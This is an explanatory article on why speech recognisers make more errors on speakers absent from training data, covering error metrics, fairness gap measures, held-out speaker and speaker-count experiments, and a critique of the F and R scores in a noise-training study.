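# Accuracy gaps between seen and unseen speakers in speech recognition, and the effect of noise training and input features

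## What counts as an unseen speaker, and how the gap is measured

Automatic speech recognition converts speech into text, or into one command from a fixed list. Developers train a recogniser by adjusting a neural network until its output for a set of recordings comes close to their known transcripts. Most people who later use the recogniser are not in those recordings. A *seen speaker* has recordings in the labelled training data, and an *unseen speaker* has none. Recognisers tend to make more mistakes on unseen speakers. They also make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others, such as groups that share an accent, an ethnicity or a gender. Research papers often treat these two problems as one, although a remedy such as training on noisy speech may affect only one of them.

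### From a recording to words

A microphone delivers a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings, typically 16,000 per second for speech. A network can work on the waveform directly, but most recognisers first compute features, which describe each short slice of sound more compactly. The *mel spectrogram* records how much energy each slice has in a few dozen frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them. *MFCCs* (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients) compress those energies into a shorter list of numbers that keeps the broad shape of the spectrum but loses fine detail. *Self-supervised features* are the internal outputs of a large network, such as HuBERT or WavLM, trained on speech without transcripts, typically by predicting what belongs in hidden stretches of audio. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models* (Baranger and Maison, 2025) compares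 raw waveforms, 64-band mel spectrograms, 20 MFCCs and HuBERT outputs as inputs.

A command recogniser scores each command and picks the one with the highest score. In the transcription system used in *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (Sullivan, Shibano and Abdul-Mageed, 2022), the network outputs a probability for every character, and for a blank symbol, at each time step. The simplest decoder picks the likeliest symbol at each step, merges repeats and drops the blanks. Many systems add a language model, which scores how plausible a sequence of words is, so that "the cat chased the rat" scores higher than "the mat chased the rat". A language model can therefore correct some of the errors caused by an unfamiliar voice if the sentence is an ordinary one, but a one-word command gives it no context to use.

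Voices differ partly for anatomical reasons. The distance from vocal cords to lips averages 14–14.5 cm in women and 17–18 cm in men, according to *Adults’ Perception of Children’s Vowel Production*, and is only 6–8 cm at birth. A shorter tube resonates at higher frequencies. *Development of voice perception is dissociated across gender cues in school-age children* puts the difference between male and female resonances at around 3.6 semitones, or a little over 20% in frequency. These resonances also distinguish vowels, so a frequency that marks one vowel in a man's voice can mark a different vowel in a child's. Voices also differ in pitch, which depends on how fast the vocal cords vibrate. Children stretch their speech sounds and vary more between utterances, as *Speaker effects in language comprehension* (2024) notes. Accent changes which sounds a speaker uses for a given word.

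A recording carries all of this in a single signal. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, stresses that a developer can delete a gendered word from a text but has no comparable way to remove the speaker from a recording. Training adjusts the network only to reduce errors on the training recordings, so it can rely on any regularity in them, including those peculiar to the training voices. If every training speaker is an adult, the network can learn a boundary between two vowels that suits adult vocal tracts but fails for a six-year-old. With few speakers and many recordings of each, it can also fit individual habits. One old countermeasure, which *Using Data Augmentations and VTLN to Reduce Bias* (2023) applies to Dutch, stretches or squeezes the frequency axis by a factor between 0.80 and 1.20 to bring each voice closer to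 a reference speaker. This addresses differences in vocal tract length but not in accent.

### Counting errors and adding noise

For commands, the error rate is just the share of clips that the recogniser labels wrongly. For sentences the usual measure is the *word error rate* (WER):

WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

Suppose someone says "please turn off the kitchen light" and the recogniser outputs "please turn of kitchen light now". One word is wrong ("of"), one is missing ("the") and one is extra ("now"), so the WER is 3/6, or 50%. The *character error rate* (CER) applies the same count to characters and comes to 9/33, or about 27%. CER is the better choice for languages that do not put spaces between words, or that express a whole clause in one long word, where a single wrong sound makes the entire word count as an error under WER. Because extra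 words count as errors, WER can exceed 100%. In *WAXAL*, a corpus of African languages, Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) measured an average WER of 122.5% for OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 before they adapted it to those languages.

*Noise training* means training on speech into which someone has mixed background noise. The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) states how strong the speech is relative to that noise, in decibels:

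SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB, the speech and the noise have equal power. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −5 dB the noise has about three times the power of the speech. Baranger and Maison picked a random stretch of noise and a random SNR between −5 and 25 dB for each training clip, so the clips ranged from barely intelligible to nearly clean.

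### Three comparisons that share a name

The most literal comparison of seen and unseen speakers changes only whether the test speakers contributed training data. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) makes this comparison for a related task, detecting depression from speech. Its test set has 714 segments from 38 people. One training set has 5,117 segments from 151 other people, and the second replaces 714 of those with segments from the 38 test speakers that are not in the test set. The training sets are the same size and the test set is identical, so a difference in accuracy must come from swapping in the test speakers' own speech.

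Speech recognition experiments rarely isolate the effect of unseen speakers cleanly. Diack and colleagues first divided their recordings at random, so the same people appeared in training and test, and later re-divided 13 languages so that no speaker appeared in both. They then fine-tuned three existing models, training them further on the new data. With the new division, average WER rose by 2.0 points for Whisper-large-v3, 2.1 for Meta's MMS-1B-all and 3.2 for Google's Gemma 3n. The new division also changed which recordings were in the test set, so these figures are only a rough estimate of the effect of unseen speakers. A small gap also doesn't always mean that a model handles unseen speakers well. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an audit of emotion recognisers, subtracts accuracy on separate speakers from accuracy on shared speakers and warns that a poor model may show hardly any drop because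 it never fitted its training data.

Testing on a different corpus, or *corpus shift*, changes the microphones, rooms, accents and wording along with the speakers. In the WAXAL results, Whisper-large-v3 fine-tuned on Luganda had a WER of 24.3% on WAXAL's own unseen speakers, who described pictures in their own words. Its WER was 38.3%, 47.7% and 54.3% on three other Luganda test sets, which were also excluded from fine-tuning. If speaker absence adds two or three points to WER and a change of corpus adds 14 to 30, most of the larger increase presumably comes from something other than unfamiliar voices.

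Baranger and Maison merge the two comparisons. They trained on Google Speech Commands, a set of 105,829 clips, each a second or less, in which 2,618 people say one of 35 words into a phone or laptop. They tested on matching words from Common Voice and from an older Texas Instruments collection, and called the difference in accuracy the gap "between seen and unseen speakers". By their own account, however, the validation and test speakers in Google Speech Commands are also absent from training. All the test speakers are therefore unseen, and the gap they measured is the effect of corpus shift. With clean training and mel spectrograms, the best error rate was lower on the Texas Instruments test set (0.4%) than on the Google Speech Commands one (2.7%), although having unseen speakers would not make recognition easier. The Texas Instruments test contained only the ten digits, which probably explains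 much of the difference.

Common Voice, which appears throughout this literature, is a collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, checked by other volunteers. Ardila, Branson and colleagues (2019), in *Common Voice*, describe about 2,500 hours of recordings, and Diack and colleagues report over 19,000 hours in 290 languages by 2026. The designers put each speaker in only one of the training, development and test sets because they believed overlap would skew results. Speakers can choose whether to state their age, gender and accent.

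The remaining comparison is between *speaker groups*. *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Fair-Speech, a set of about 26,500 voice commands from 593 paid speakers in the United States, who reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, income band and first language. They answered prompts in their own words instead of reading a script. Meta built the set for evaluation only, so all 593 count as unseen. A recogniser that Meta had trained on 29,800 hours of transcribed video got 6.8% of words wrong for women and 12.1% for men. Both groups were unseen, so that alone cannot explain the difference. The training data may have contained less speech like the men's, or the men may have spoken in ways that are harder to transcribe. Some of the gender gap may also reflect ethnicity, because this model's error rate was highest for Black speakers,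 and men contributed many more of that group's recordings than women did.

Google Speech Commands cannot support this kind of comparison as it stands, because Warden (2018) chose not to collect information on gender or ethnicity, for privacy reasons.

The choice of splits can help separate the effect of an unfamiliar speaker from that of an unfamiliar group. Sullivan and colleagues worked with 24 non-native speakers of English, four for each of six first languages. One split includes every speaker in both training and test. Another holds out one speaker per accent and keeps the other three in training. A third holds out all four speakers of an accent, so both the voices and the accent are new at test time. Any extra errors in the third split, compared with the second, are more likely to come from the missing accent than from the missing speaker.

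With so few speakers, though, the result depends heavily on who is in the test set. Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux (2022), in *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation*, tried ten ways of dividing the data for five languages with very little data. Error rates varied greatly with the choice of held-out speaker, but the average over all held-out speakers was comparable to the average over random splits. The result for a single held-out speaker is therefore weak evidence about unseen speakers in general. Training sets can also have few speakers. In an early Common Voice experiment, the Tatar training set had 11,187 clips from three people.

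### Unseen at which stage?

Many recognisers are now trained in several rounds, and a speaker left out of one round can appear in another. The wav2vec 2.0 model that Sullivan and colleagues fine-tuned on those 24 speakers had already been trained on 960 hours of audiobook recordings and then on another 53,200 hours with machine-generated transcripts. A held-out speaker in their experiment is new to the fine-tuning stage, but the model was trained on a great many other voices before that, which is one reason to expect self-supervised features to help with unfamiliar speakers.

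Earlier training can also expose a model to the test dataset or its speakers. Diack and colleagues used FLEURS, a set of read sentences in 102 languages, as an outside test for their models, but Meta had already trained MMS-1B-all on the FLEURS training portion. FLEURS was therefore not an outside test for that model before fine-tuning. WAXAL includes roughly 11,760 hours of untranscribed recordings in addition to its labelled part, and a developer who pre-trained on those could easily include the test speakers' voices. Those speakers would still count as unseen under the definition above, because the training data contained no labelled recordings of them.

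Even labelled data needs checking for speaker overlap. Volunteers who read audiobooks often record chapters of several books, and the standard split of MLS, a corpus of such recordings, puts chapters by some readers in both training and test. *Component-Aware Differential Privacy for Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (2026) reports that 8 of 316 training speakers are also in the test set. This overlap is small, but it would matter more in a study whose whole effect was two points of WER.

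### Gaps between groups

The *group gap* is the difference in error rate between speaker groups, in percentage points. With more than two groups, the usual figure is the distance between the worst-served and the best-served. The *max/min ratio* divides the worst-served group's error rate by the best-served group's. They can move in opposite directions, as in the invented example in the first two rows here:

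| Case | Best-served group | Worst-served group | Group gap | Max/min ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, before a change | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| Invented, after the change | 4% | 10% | 6 points | 2.5 |
| Fair-Speech by income, smaller model | 6.99% | 10.13% | 3.14 points | 1.45 |
| Fair-Speech by income, larger model | 3.07% | 4.95% | 1.88 points | 1.61 |

In the invented case, the worst-served group's error rate falls from 20% to 10% and the other group's from 10% to 4%. The gap narrows from ten points to six, but the ratio rises from 2 to 2.5 because the second group's rate fell by a larger proportion. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, work out the general condition. If the higher rate *p* changes by δp and the lower rate *q* by δq, the gap shrinks when δp < δq, but the ratio shrinks only when δp/p < δq/q. When both rates are falling, the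 ratio therefore shrinks only if the worse-off group improves by the larger proportion. In their historical example, the difference between Black and white infant mortality rates in the United States fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births between 1950 and 1988, while the ratio rose from 1.64 to 2.07.

The Fair-Speech rows are real speech recognition results. Veliche and colleagues compared the video-trained model with a larger one trained on over two million hours of mostly machine-transcribed audio. Everyone's error rate fell, but the highest earners' fell proportionally the most. They reported a wider gap because they used a relative measure. In percentage points, the gap narrowed by 40%. To interpret a claim that a method "reduces bias", readers need to know which measure it uses, and preferably the error rates themselves.

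Neither measure shows whether the system works well. Lin and colleagues point out that a narrow gap is not a success if the system works badly for every group. Both measures are also calculated from the two most extreme groups, which makes them unstable when a group is small. One of Fair-Speech's seven ethnic categories has 17 speakers, so a few unusually clear or difficult voices could determine the result of the whole comparison.

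## Experiments that change which speakers are in the training data

Speech recognition researchers rarely compare training sets that differ only in whether they include the test speakers, so most evidence on how much accuracy drops for unseen speakers is less direct. Some studies re-split an existing corpus, and others train a finished model further on one person's speech. Still others keep the hours of training speech fixed and vary the number of speakers, which shows how quickly accuracy on unseen speakers improves as the training set includes more people.

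### Holding out one speaker at a time

For Fongbe, Wolof and Iban, Liu and colleagues trained a recogniser on everyone except one person, tested it on that person, and repeated this for every speaker. They compared the results with random splits, which put about a fifth of the audio in the test set and let the same people appear in both the training and test sets. The Swahili recordings had no speaker labels, so they held out one recording date at a time. The fifth language, which they call Language H, is an endangered language from North America. All of its recordings come from one female elder, and they held out fieldwork sessions.

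| Language | Held out each time | Average WER, held out | Average WER, random splits | Range, held out | Range, random splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fongbe | 1 of 27 speakers | 32.55% | 31.99% | 54.74 points | 4.90 points |
| Wolof | 1 of 18 speakers | 28.91% | 28.43% | 19.74 points | 1.20 points |
| Iban | 1 of 23 speakers | 16.92% | 14.35% | 12.71 points | 2.19 points |
| Swahili | 1 of 36 recording dates | 26.31% | 25.83% | 17.59 points | 2.09 points |
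| Language H, checked transcripts | 1 of 17 sessions | 55.73% | 55.27% | 31.82 points | 5.44 points |
| Language H, rougher transcripts | 1 of 34 sessions | 51.65% | 52.85% | 25.25 points | 4.63 points |

In Fongbe and Wolof, average WER was only about half a point higher when the test speaker was absent from training. In Iban it was 2.6 points higher, which is 18% more errors. Differences between speakers were far larger, with the worst-recognised Fongbe speaker's error rate 54.7 points above the best-recognised one's, although neither was in the training data when tested. Error rates hardly vary between random splits because each random test set contains some speech from every speaker, so easy and difficult voices average out.

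So leaving a speaker out of the training data seems to raise error rates only a little on average. Whether it raises them a lot for some speakers is less clear than the ranges suggest, because Liu and colleagues don't give each person's error rate when that person is in the training data. A Fongbe speaker with a very high held-out error rate may have mumbled or recorded next to a busy road, and might have done nearly as badly with her own speech in training. Error rates can also vary widely for a single speaker. In Language H, the elder is always in the training data, yet her best and worst sessions differ by 25 points in one part of the collection and 32 in the other. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, since the checked sessions average under six minutes of speech.

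The small average is also uncertain. With one speaker held out, the recogniser trained on roughly 95% of the audio, against 80% for the random splits, and the extra training data could offset part of the accuracy lost on unseen speakers. The recogniser was also an older type, whose software transformed each speaker's MFCCs before training to make different voices more alike. This makes an unseen speaker's voice less unfamiliar to the network. In Iban, how much a person had recorded was related to their error rate, and a random test set gives more weight to people who recorded more, which could have raised or lowered the 2.6-point figure for that language.

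Results with newer models are similar, though. The rise of two to three points that Diack and colleagues measured in 13 African languages, with 165 to 240 speakers per language, amounts to 4–8% more errors. *The Influence of Dataset Partitioning on Dysfluency Detection Systems* (Bayerl, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) also found only slightly better scores in a related task, detecting stutters, when the same speakers could appear in both the training and test data.

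One unusual speaker can still skew results on a small test set. *Phoneme-identity depth profiles do not reliably predict LoRA placement for dysarthric ASR* (2026) reports that adapting a recogniser to Chinese speakers with dysarthria, a motor disorder that makes speech slurred or uneven, cut the overall CER for six test speakers by 2.18 points. Leaving out one speaker, who went against the trend, raises the apparent benefit to 5.53 points. That speaker also accounted for nearly all the variation between repeated training runs.

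### Adding a person's own recordings

The effect of unfamiliar sentences can easily be mistaken for the effect of unfamiliar speakers. In one of their other splits, Liu and colleagues filled the test set with the sentences that were least predictable under their language model. WER was 13 to 21 points above the random-split average in every language except Language H. If many people in a corpus read the same prompts, a random split tests the recogniser on familiar sentences as well as familiar speakers, and a comparison with held-out speakers may mix up the effects of sentences and speakers.

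Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, separated the effect of new speakers from the effect of new sentences. They had about 950 hours of training recordings from over 1,100 people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or stroke. For this analysis they fine-tuned a public recogniser called Parakeet, holding back some recordings of 300 training speakers and all recordings of 124 other people. On sentences that were not in the training data, the character error rate (CER) was 5.0% for the familiar speakers and 6.4% for the new ones. New speakers saying familiar sentences had a CER of 2.6%. Familiar sentences tended to be short commands, but a clear difference between familiar and new sentences remained after the researchers matched recordings by length (4.9% against 8.3%).

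Even the 1.4-point difference between familiar and new speakers probably overstates the effect of leaving a speaker out of the training data. Before fine-tuning, Parakeet already had a slightly higher error rate on the new speakers (9.9% against 9.3%), and subtracting that gap leaves an effect of about one point. Whisper, which was not fine-tuned on this data either, had a larger gap, at 11.9% against 8.7%. If Whisper's error rates better reflect how difficult these people are to understand, the whole difference could come from who happened to be in each group. The familiar speakers' test recordings also came from the same sessions as their training recordings, so sharing a microphone and room may account for some of the difference.

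Being in the training data has a detectable effect, even among more than a hundred hours of other people's speech. In *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features*, Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues (2024) trained recognisers on audiobook recordings. They then used a recogniser's mistakes and confidence on recordings it had never processed to judge whether the speaker had been in the training data. They were right about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They suspect that the way they assembled their test data affected this result, and accuracy fell to 64% when they developed the method on a recogniser with a different design. Even a detectable effect may change the number of word errors only slightly.

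In shared models like these, one person supplies a tiny fraction of the training speech. The benefit is much larger when the model is then trained further on that person's recordings alone. Raja, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) studied eight people with dysarthria in *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition*. For each person, they fine-tuned Whisper-small on six of the others, used the seventh to select the model, and then continued training on the person's own recordings. They kept the test prompts out of everyone's training data. Average WER was 70.9% with no fine-tuning, 49.3% after training on the other people's speech, and 36.5% after further training on the person's own. The paper gives more prominence to a figure of 32.6%, but that figure uses the best of seven models for each person.

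The table shows the eight people in order of a clinical score for control of the muscles used in speech, where 64 is normal.

| Speaker | Clinical score | WER, no fine-tuning | WER, other people only | WER, own speech added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M03 | 61.6 | 7.1% | 9.8% | 9.1% |
| F03 | 61.3 | 43.4% | 34.6% | 29.5% |
| F04 | 61.3 | 14.0% | 12.6% | 10.1% |
| M05 | 39.8 | 89.3% | 67.9% | 64.8% |
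| M01 | 37.8 | 99.5% | 65.4% | 44.3% |
| M02 | 37.8 | 81.7% | 66.8% | 36.0% |
| F01 | 37.1 | 83.3% | 53.6% | 41.3% |
| M04 | 32.8 | 149.3% | 83.8% | 57.1% |

For the three people with nearly normal scores, including their own recordings in the training data reduced WER by 2.7 points on average, close to the figures from the African languages. For the other five the average reduction was 18.8 points, although M05's WER fell by only three. Eight people are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference makes sense. Adding a person's recordings helps little when others in the training data already sound similar, and someone with severe dysarthria may pronounce a sound in a way that nobody else in the data does.

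Raja and colleagues also tested each personal model on the other seven people. On average, models fine-tuned on one other person got 57% of words wrong, compared with 36.5% for models fine-tuned on the test speaker alone. Each model was fine-tuned on one person's speech, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of whose voice was used, though people recorded different amounts.

In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024) found a gap of similar size with far more training data. They used roughly 1,160 hours of disordered speech from 1,246 people, collected by Google. A recogniser with about 140 million parameters, fine-tuned on this collection, had a WER of 26.4% on people outside it. Versions of the same recogniser trained on each person's own recordings reached 11.3% on the same 1,134 test recordings. The researchers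 kept test phrases out of the shared model's training data but don't say whether they did this for the personal models, so phrases that appeared in both training and testing may account for some of the 15-point gap.

A shared model with two billion parameters did much better on these unseen speakers, at 17.5%. Tobin and colleagues did not make personal versions of this larger model, and those might have improved just as much, so the result doesn't show that a speaker's absence from the training data matters less in larger models.

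These results are better evidence of how much a personal model helps than of how much accuracy a speaker loses by being missing from a shared model's training data. But for an individual user, a personal model is often the realistic alternative, and it doesn't take many recordings. Tobin and Tomanek (2021), in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets*, set a target error rate for controlling devices at home and made personal models for 195 people with speech impairments. With 18–20 minutes of their own speech, 79% of people reached the target, and with three or four minutes, 63% did.

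Training on other people's recordings can reduce the number needed from the target speaker. In the experiments by Raja and colleagues, a model first trained on other people with dysarthria did slightly better with 128 of the target speaker's recordings than a model without that training did with 256. In *Cross-Learning Fine-Tuning Strategy for Dysarthric Speech Recognition Via CDSD database*, Xiao, Peng and Zhang (2025) report that fine-tuning on several Mandarin speakers with dysarthria at once gave up to 13.15% lower WER than fine-tuning on the target speaker alone. They attribute this partly to less overfitting to one person's speech habits.

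### The same hours from more people

If a model trained on a couple of hundred speakers recognizes most new speakers nearly as accurately as the ones it was trained on, fewer training speakers might be enough. In *More Speaking or More Speakers?*, Berrebbi, Collobert and colleagues (2022) compared training sets that each contained ten hours of transcribed audiobook speech, from 24 people (25 minutes each), 120 people (five minutes each) or 251 people (under two and a half minutes each). About half the speakers in each set were women. All the test speakers were unseen.

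They combined the ten hours with untranscribed speech in two ways. In *self-training*, a recogniser learns from the transcribed hours, transcribes the rest, and then trains on its own transcripts as well. wav2vec 2.0 starts with self-supervised training and uses the transcripts only at the end. The table gives WER on the harder of the two development sets.

| Method | Untranscribed speech | 24 labelled speakers | 120 labelled speakers | 251 labelled speakers |
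|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | 108 hours, 260 people | 28.3% | 23.2% | 23.0% |
| Self-training | 430 hours, 2,087 people | 21.0% | 15.2% | 16.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (smaller version) | 108 hours, 260 people | 47.4% | 44.3% | 43.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 (smaller version) | 430 hours, 2,087 people | 23.5% | 21.7% | 21.4% |

Increasing the number of labelled speakers from 24 to 120 removed 18–28% of the errors in self-training, but only 7–8% with wav2vec 2.0. This is probably because the first machine-made transcripts in self-training come from a model trained only on the labelled speakers. With just 24 speakers, that model makes more mistakes on other voices and then trains on those mistakes. The wav2vec 2.0 network trains on hundreds or thousands of voices before it gets any transcripts. Neither method gained much beyond 120 speakers. With training on labelled speech alone, the benefit of adding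 speakers faded at about 185.

Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, ran a harder test, with new accents as well as new speakers. They fine-tuned a multilingual Meta model on American audiobook readers and tested it on six people whose first languages were Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Arabic and Vietnamese. With the training speech fixed at five hours in total, CER fell from 19.8% with one reader to 17.3% with five (an hour each) and 15.9% with ten (half an hour each). Using 15 readers (20 minutes each) lowered it by less than half a point further.

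They also found that more training speakers lowered error in Spanish and Mandarin, where the test speakers came from regions absent from training. In Spanish, error fell slightly, from 7.8% with five speakers to 7.2% with 15. In Mandarin, with only two and a half hours of speech, CER fell from 60.3% to 39.9%. That drop is large, but a recogniser that gets 60% of characters wrong has barely learned the task, and results with five speakers varied a lot from run to run. With more hours of Mandarin, additional speakers lowered CER by only about two points, from 23.1% to 21.3%.

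Adding a reader from an audiobook corpus usually adds a new microphone, room and book as well as a new voice. Of the ten-hour sets that Berrebbi and colleagues used, the one with 24 speakers contained 12,108 different words and the one with 251 speakers contained 13,098. Synthetic speech avoids some of these differences because the experimenter can choose the text.

Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, cloned the voices of up to 80 children from one short clip each. They generated speech for 16,000 sentences from a collection of stories told by children, dividing the sentences evenly among 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 voices. They then fine-tuned Whisper-small on this synthetic speech and tested it on real children whose recordings were not used in training.

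On other children from the storytelling collection, the number of voices made almost no difference, with WER staying between 17.0% and 17.9%. On a second corpus, of children talking to a science tutor, WER was 22.2% without fine-tuning, 22.6% with five voices, 20.8% with 40 and 21.3% with 80, so fine-tuning on five voices brought no benefit there.

Goodarzi and colleagues conclude that the gains level off at about 40 voices, but their own results suggest some caution about that number. The setting with 80 voices and 200 sentences per voice appears three times in their experiments, apparently with the same data, and its WER on the second corpus was 21.0%, 21.3% and 22.1%. If repeating an experiment can change WER by a point, the 1.8-point difference between 5 and 40 voices is believable but not precisely measured, and the half-point difference between 40 and 80 is too small to interpret.

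### Where the gains level off, and what extra hours add

Improvement levels off at anywhere from about ten speakers to 185, and there is no reason to expect a single number across studies. Yong and colleagues and Goodarzi and colleagues started from models that had already processed huge amounts of speech, so a few speakers were enough to adapt them. The estimate of 185 comes from training on labelled speech alone. It is also close to the 251 speakers available, which leaves little room to see whether slower improvement continues beyond that point.

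When the total hours are fixed, adding speakers also leaves less speech per person, which may eventually reduce accuracy. *Enhancing Low-Resource ASR through Versatile TTS* (2024) generated the same texts in Min Nan, a Chinese language, with different numbers of synthetic voices. Too few voices gave poor results, but a limited number with several sentences each worked better than a new voice for every sentence. Repeating texts across voices may also help. Goodarzi and colleagues used 80 voices and 8,000 sentences in total, and WER on the second corpus was 20.9% when each text had one speaker and 19.8% when eight voices shared each text. Hearing the same words from several people may make it easier to learn which differences in sound don't matter. They call this the main driver of performance on new corpora, but a difference of about one point is limited evidence for such a strong claim.

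In the self-training experiments, increasing the labelled speech from 10 to 50 hours with the same 120 speakers cut WER from 23.2% to 14.4%, a bigger gain than the five points from having five times as many speakers. Adding untranscribed hours helped wav2vec 2.0 even more. With the same 2,087 untranscribed speakers and 24 labelled speakers, going from 108 to 430 untranscribed hours cut WER from 41.8% to 23.5%. The number of untranscribed speakers had an erratic effect. At a constant 108 hours, WER was 47.4% with 260 speakers, 46.0% with 520, 50.3% with 1,040 and 41.8% with 2,087. Berrebbi and colleagues ran each of these settings once, so some of this variation is probably chance.

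Yong and colleagues trained a recogniser on up to 40 hours of speech from a single American reader. As they added hours, CER kept falling on unseen American speakers but stayed at about 20% on the non-native speakers. With more hours, a recogniser learns more words and combinations of sounds, which helps with unseen speakers who have a similar accent but apparently very little with those who have a different one.

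Yong and colleagues found little benefit from recruiting speakers with varied accents. They held the number of English speakers at 20, with an hour each, and replaced up to four of the Americans with speakers of other accents, such as Irish or British. CER on the non-native speakers improved at first and then got worse again. Spanish showed the same pattern, and in Mandarin the added accents did not help at all. They recommend prioritising the number of speakers over the variety of accents. However, the test was mild, because at least 16 of the 20 English speakers were still American and each added accent had only one speaker. An Irish or Canadian reader also may not do much to prepare a recogniser for someone whose first language is Korean. Adding many speakers from the groups that a recogniser serves worst could have a quite different effect.

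## A controlled experiment crossing noise training with input features

Mixing noise into existing recordings or changing the input features costs very little compared with recruiting more speakers. In July 2025 Baranger and Maison tested both changes on spoken commands. They trained networks on clean and noisy versions of one corpus, with several kinds of input, and tested them on noisy speech and on two other corpora. They conclude that noise training can narrow the gap between seen and unseen speakers, but the error rates of their best networks suggest the opposite. This disagreement comes mostly from how they scored the gap.

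### Forty networks and five kinds of training

All the labelled training speech came from Google Speech Commands. "Clean" training on this corpus means only that nobody added noise to the recordings. Warden asked his volunteers to record alone in a room with the door closed, but they used their own phones and laptops wherever they were, and he wanted the data to include some background sound.

The 40 networks belong to five architectures. The simplest, which Baranger and Maison call a DNN, passes short stretches of the recording through fully connected layers and then pools the results over time. The second adds recurrent layers that carry information both forward and backward through the clip. The third uses one-dimensional convolutions over time. The last two are convolutional networks that process a spectrogram as an image. One has three convolutional layers, and the other, CNN14, has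 six convolutional blocks. The researchers varied the width of every architecture and also tried versions of four of them with fewer layers. The resulting networks ranged from weak to strong, so the researchers could check whether a result held generally or only for one well-tuned model.

The experiment compared five training conditions: clean speech, speech with vehicle noise, speech with impulsive noise (short, sudden sounds), speech with both kinds of noise, and SpecAugment. SpecAugment hides random blocks of time and frequency in the features without adding sound. The noisy clips had SNRs between −5 and 25 dB.

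The inputs were raw waveforms, mel spectrograms, MFCCs or HuBERT features. Only the HuBERT features include information from speech outside Google Speech Commands. MFCCs discard detail that may matter more for some voices than others, but this experiment was not designed to test this.

Each network was then tested on the ordinary Google Speech Commands test set. Other tests added noise at 5 dB, using noise of the types used in training as well as new types. The rest used words from Common Voice and the Texas Instruments collection.

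### The F and R scores

Baranger and Maison summarise each change with two scores. Let *x* be a network's accuracy on the home test and *y* its accuracy on another test, both as fractions between 0 and 1. Let *x′* and *y′* be the accuracies of the same network after the change, such as switching from clean to noise training. The first score is

F = mean of [(x′ − x) + (y′ − y)]

with the mean taken over the networks. If a network goes from 95% to 96% on the home test and from 70% to 80% on a noisy one, its contribution is 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11.

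They call F "Fairness", but it doesn't compare groups of speakers. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of clips from men and women, and a recogniser gets 90% right for both. If a change raised accuracy to 98% for men but lowered it to 86% for women, overall accuracy would rise to 92%. F would also rise, despite the new 12-point gap between men and women. F also adds the two tests together, so a large gain on the home test can hide a loss on the other.

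The second score, R, for "Robustness", is about the distance between the two accuracies:

R = mean of [d / d′] − 1, where d = |x − y| / √2

When home accuracy is plotted against accuracy on the other test, a network that does equally well on both lies on the diagonal. The network's distance from that diagonal is *d* before the change and *d′* after it. The √2 comes from measuring at right angles to the diagonal, and it cancels when *d* is divided by *d′*. R is 0 if the distance stays the same, 1 if it halves and −0.5 if it doubles.

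### Noise training helped with noise and hurt on Common Voice

Noise training raised F by as much as 0.18 on the noisy tests. If home accuracy barely changed, this means that accuracy on the noisy test rose by about 18 percentage points on average, which anyone giving a command in a car would notice.

On Common Voice, the F scores for noise training ran from −0.05 to −0.09. Summed over the home test and Common Voice, the average network therefore lost between five and nine points of accuracy. The error rates of the best networks show where the loss occurred:

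| Input | Training | Error rate, Google Speech Commands | Error rate, Common Voice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram | Clean | 2.7% | 2.8% | 0.1 points |
| Mel spectrogram | With noise | 2.1% | 5.4% | 3.3 points |
| HuBERT features | With noise | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.5 points |

With mel spectrograms, noise training cut errors by about a fifth on the home test but nearly doubled them on Common Voice. The gap between the two error rates grew from 0.1 to 3.3 points. Switching to HuBERT features while keeping the noise training lowered both error rates and narrowed the gap to 0.5 points.

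The home test has about 11,000 clips, so a tenth of a point is roughly 11 clips, and the 0.1-point difference after clean training is too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the lead of the best of the 40 networks is also due to luck. The best network may differ between the two tests, in which case the difference between the best error rates isn't the gap of any single network. These problems are unlikely to explain the increase from 2.8% to 5.4%, and the negative F scores show that the loss was not confined to the best network.

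### How R can rise while the gap widens

Baranger and Maison nevertheless obtained positive R scores for noise training and took them to mean that it narrows the gap between seen and unseen speakers. Applying the formula to only the best networks gives the opposite result. For mel spectrograms, d / d′ is 0.1 / 3.3, so R is about −0.97, near the minimum of −1. Both results can be correct because R is an average over all the networks and has some awkward properties.

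The score R treats increases and decreases in the gap unequally. It never falls below −1, however large the gap grows, but it rises without limit as the gap shrinks towards zero. A network that happens to be almost exactly on the diagonal, where the gap is zero, can therefore outweigh all the others in the mean. If one network's gap doubles and another's halves, they contribute −0.5 and 1, so the mean is 0.25 even though the two changes are equal and opposite in proportion.

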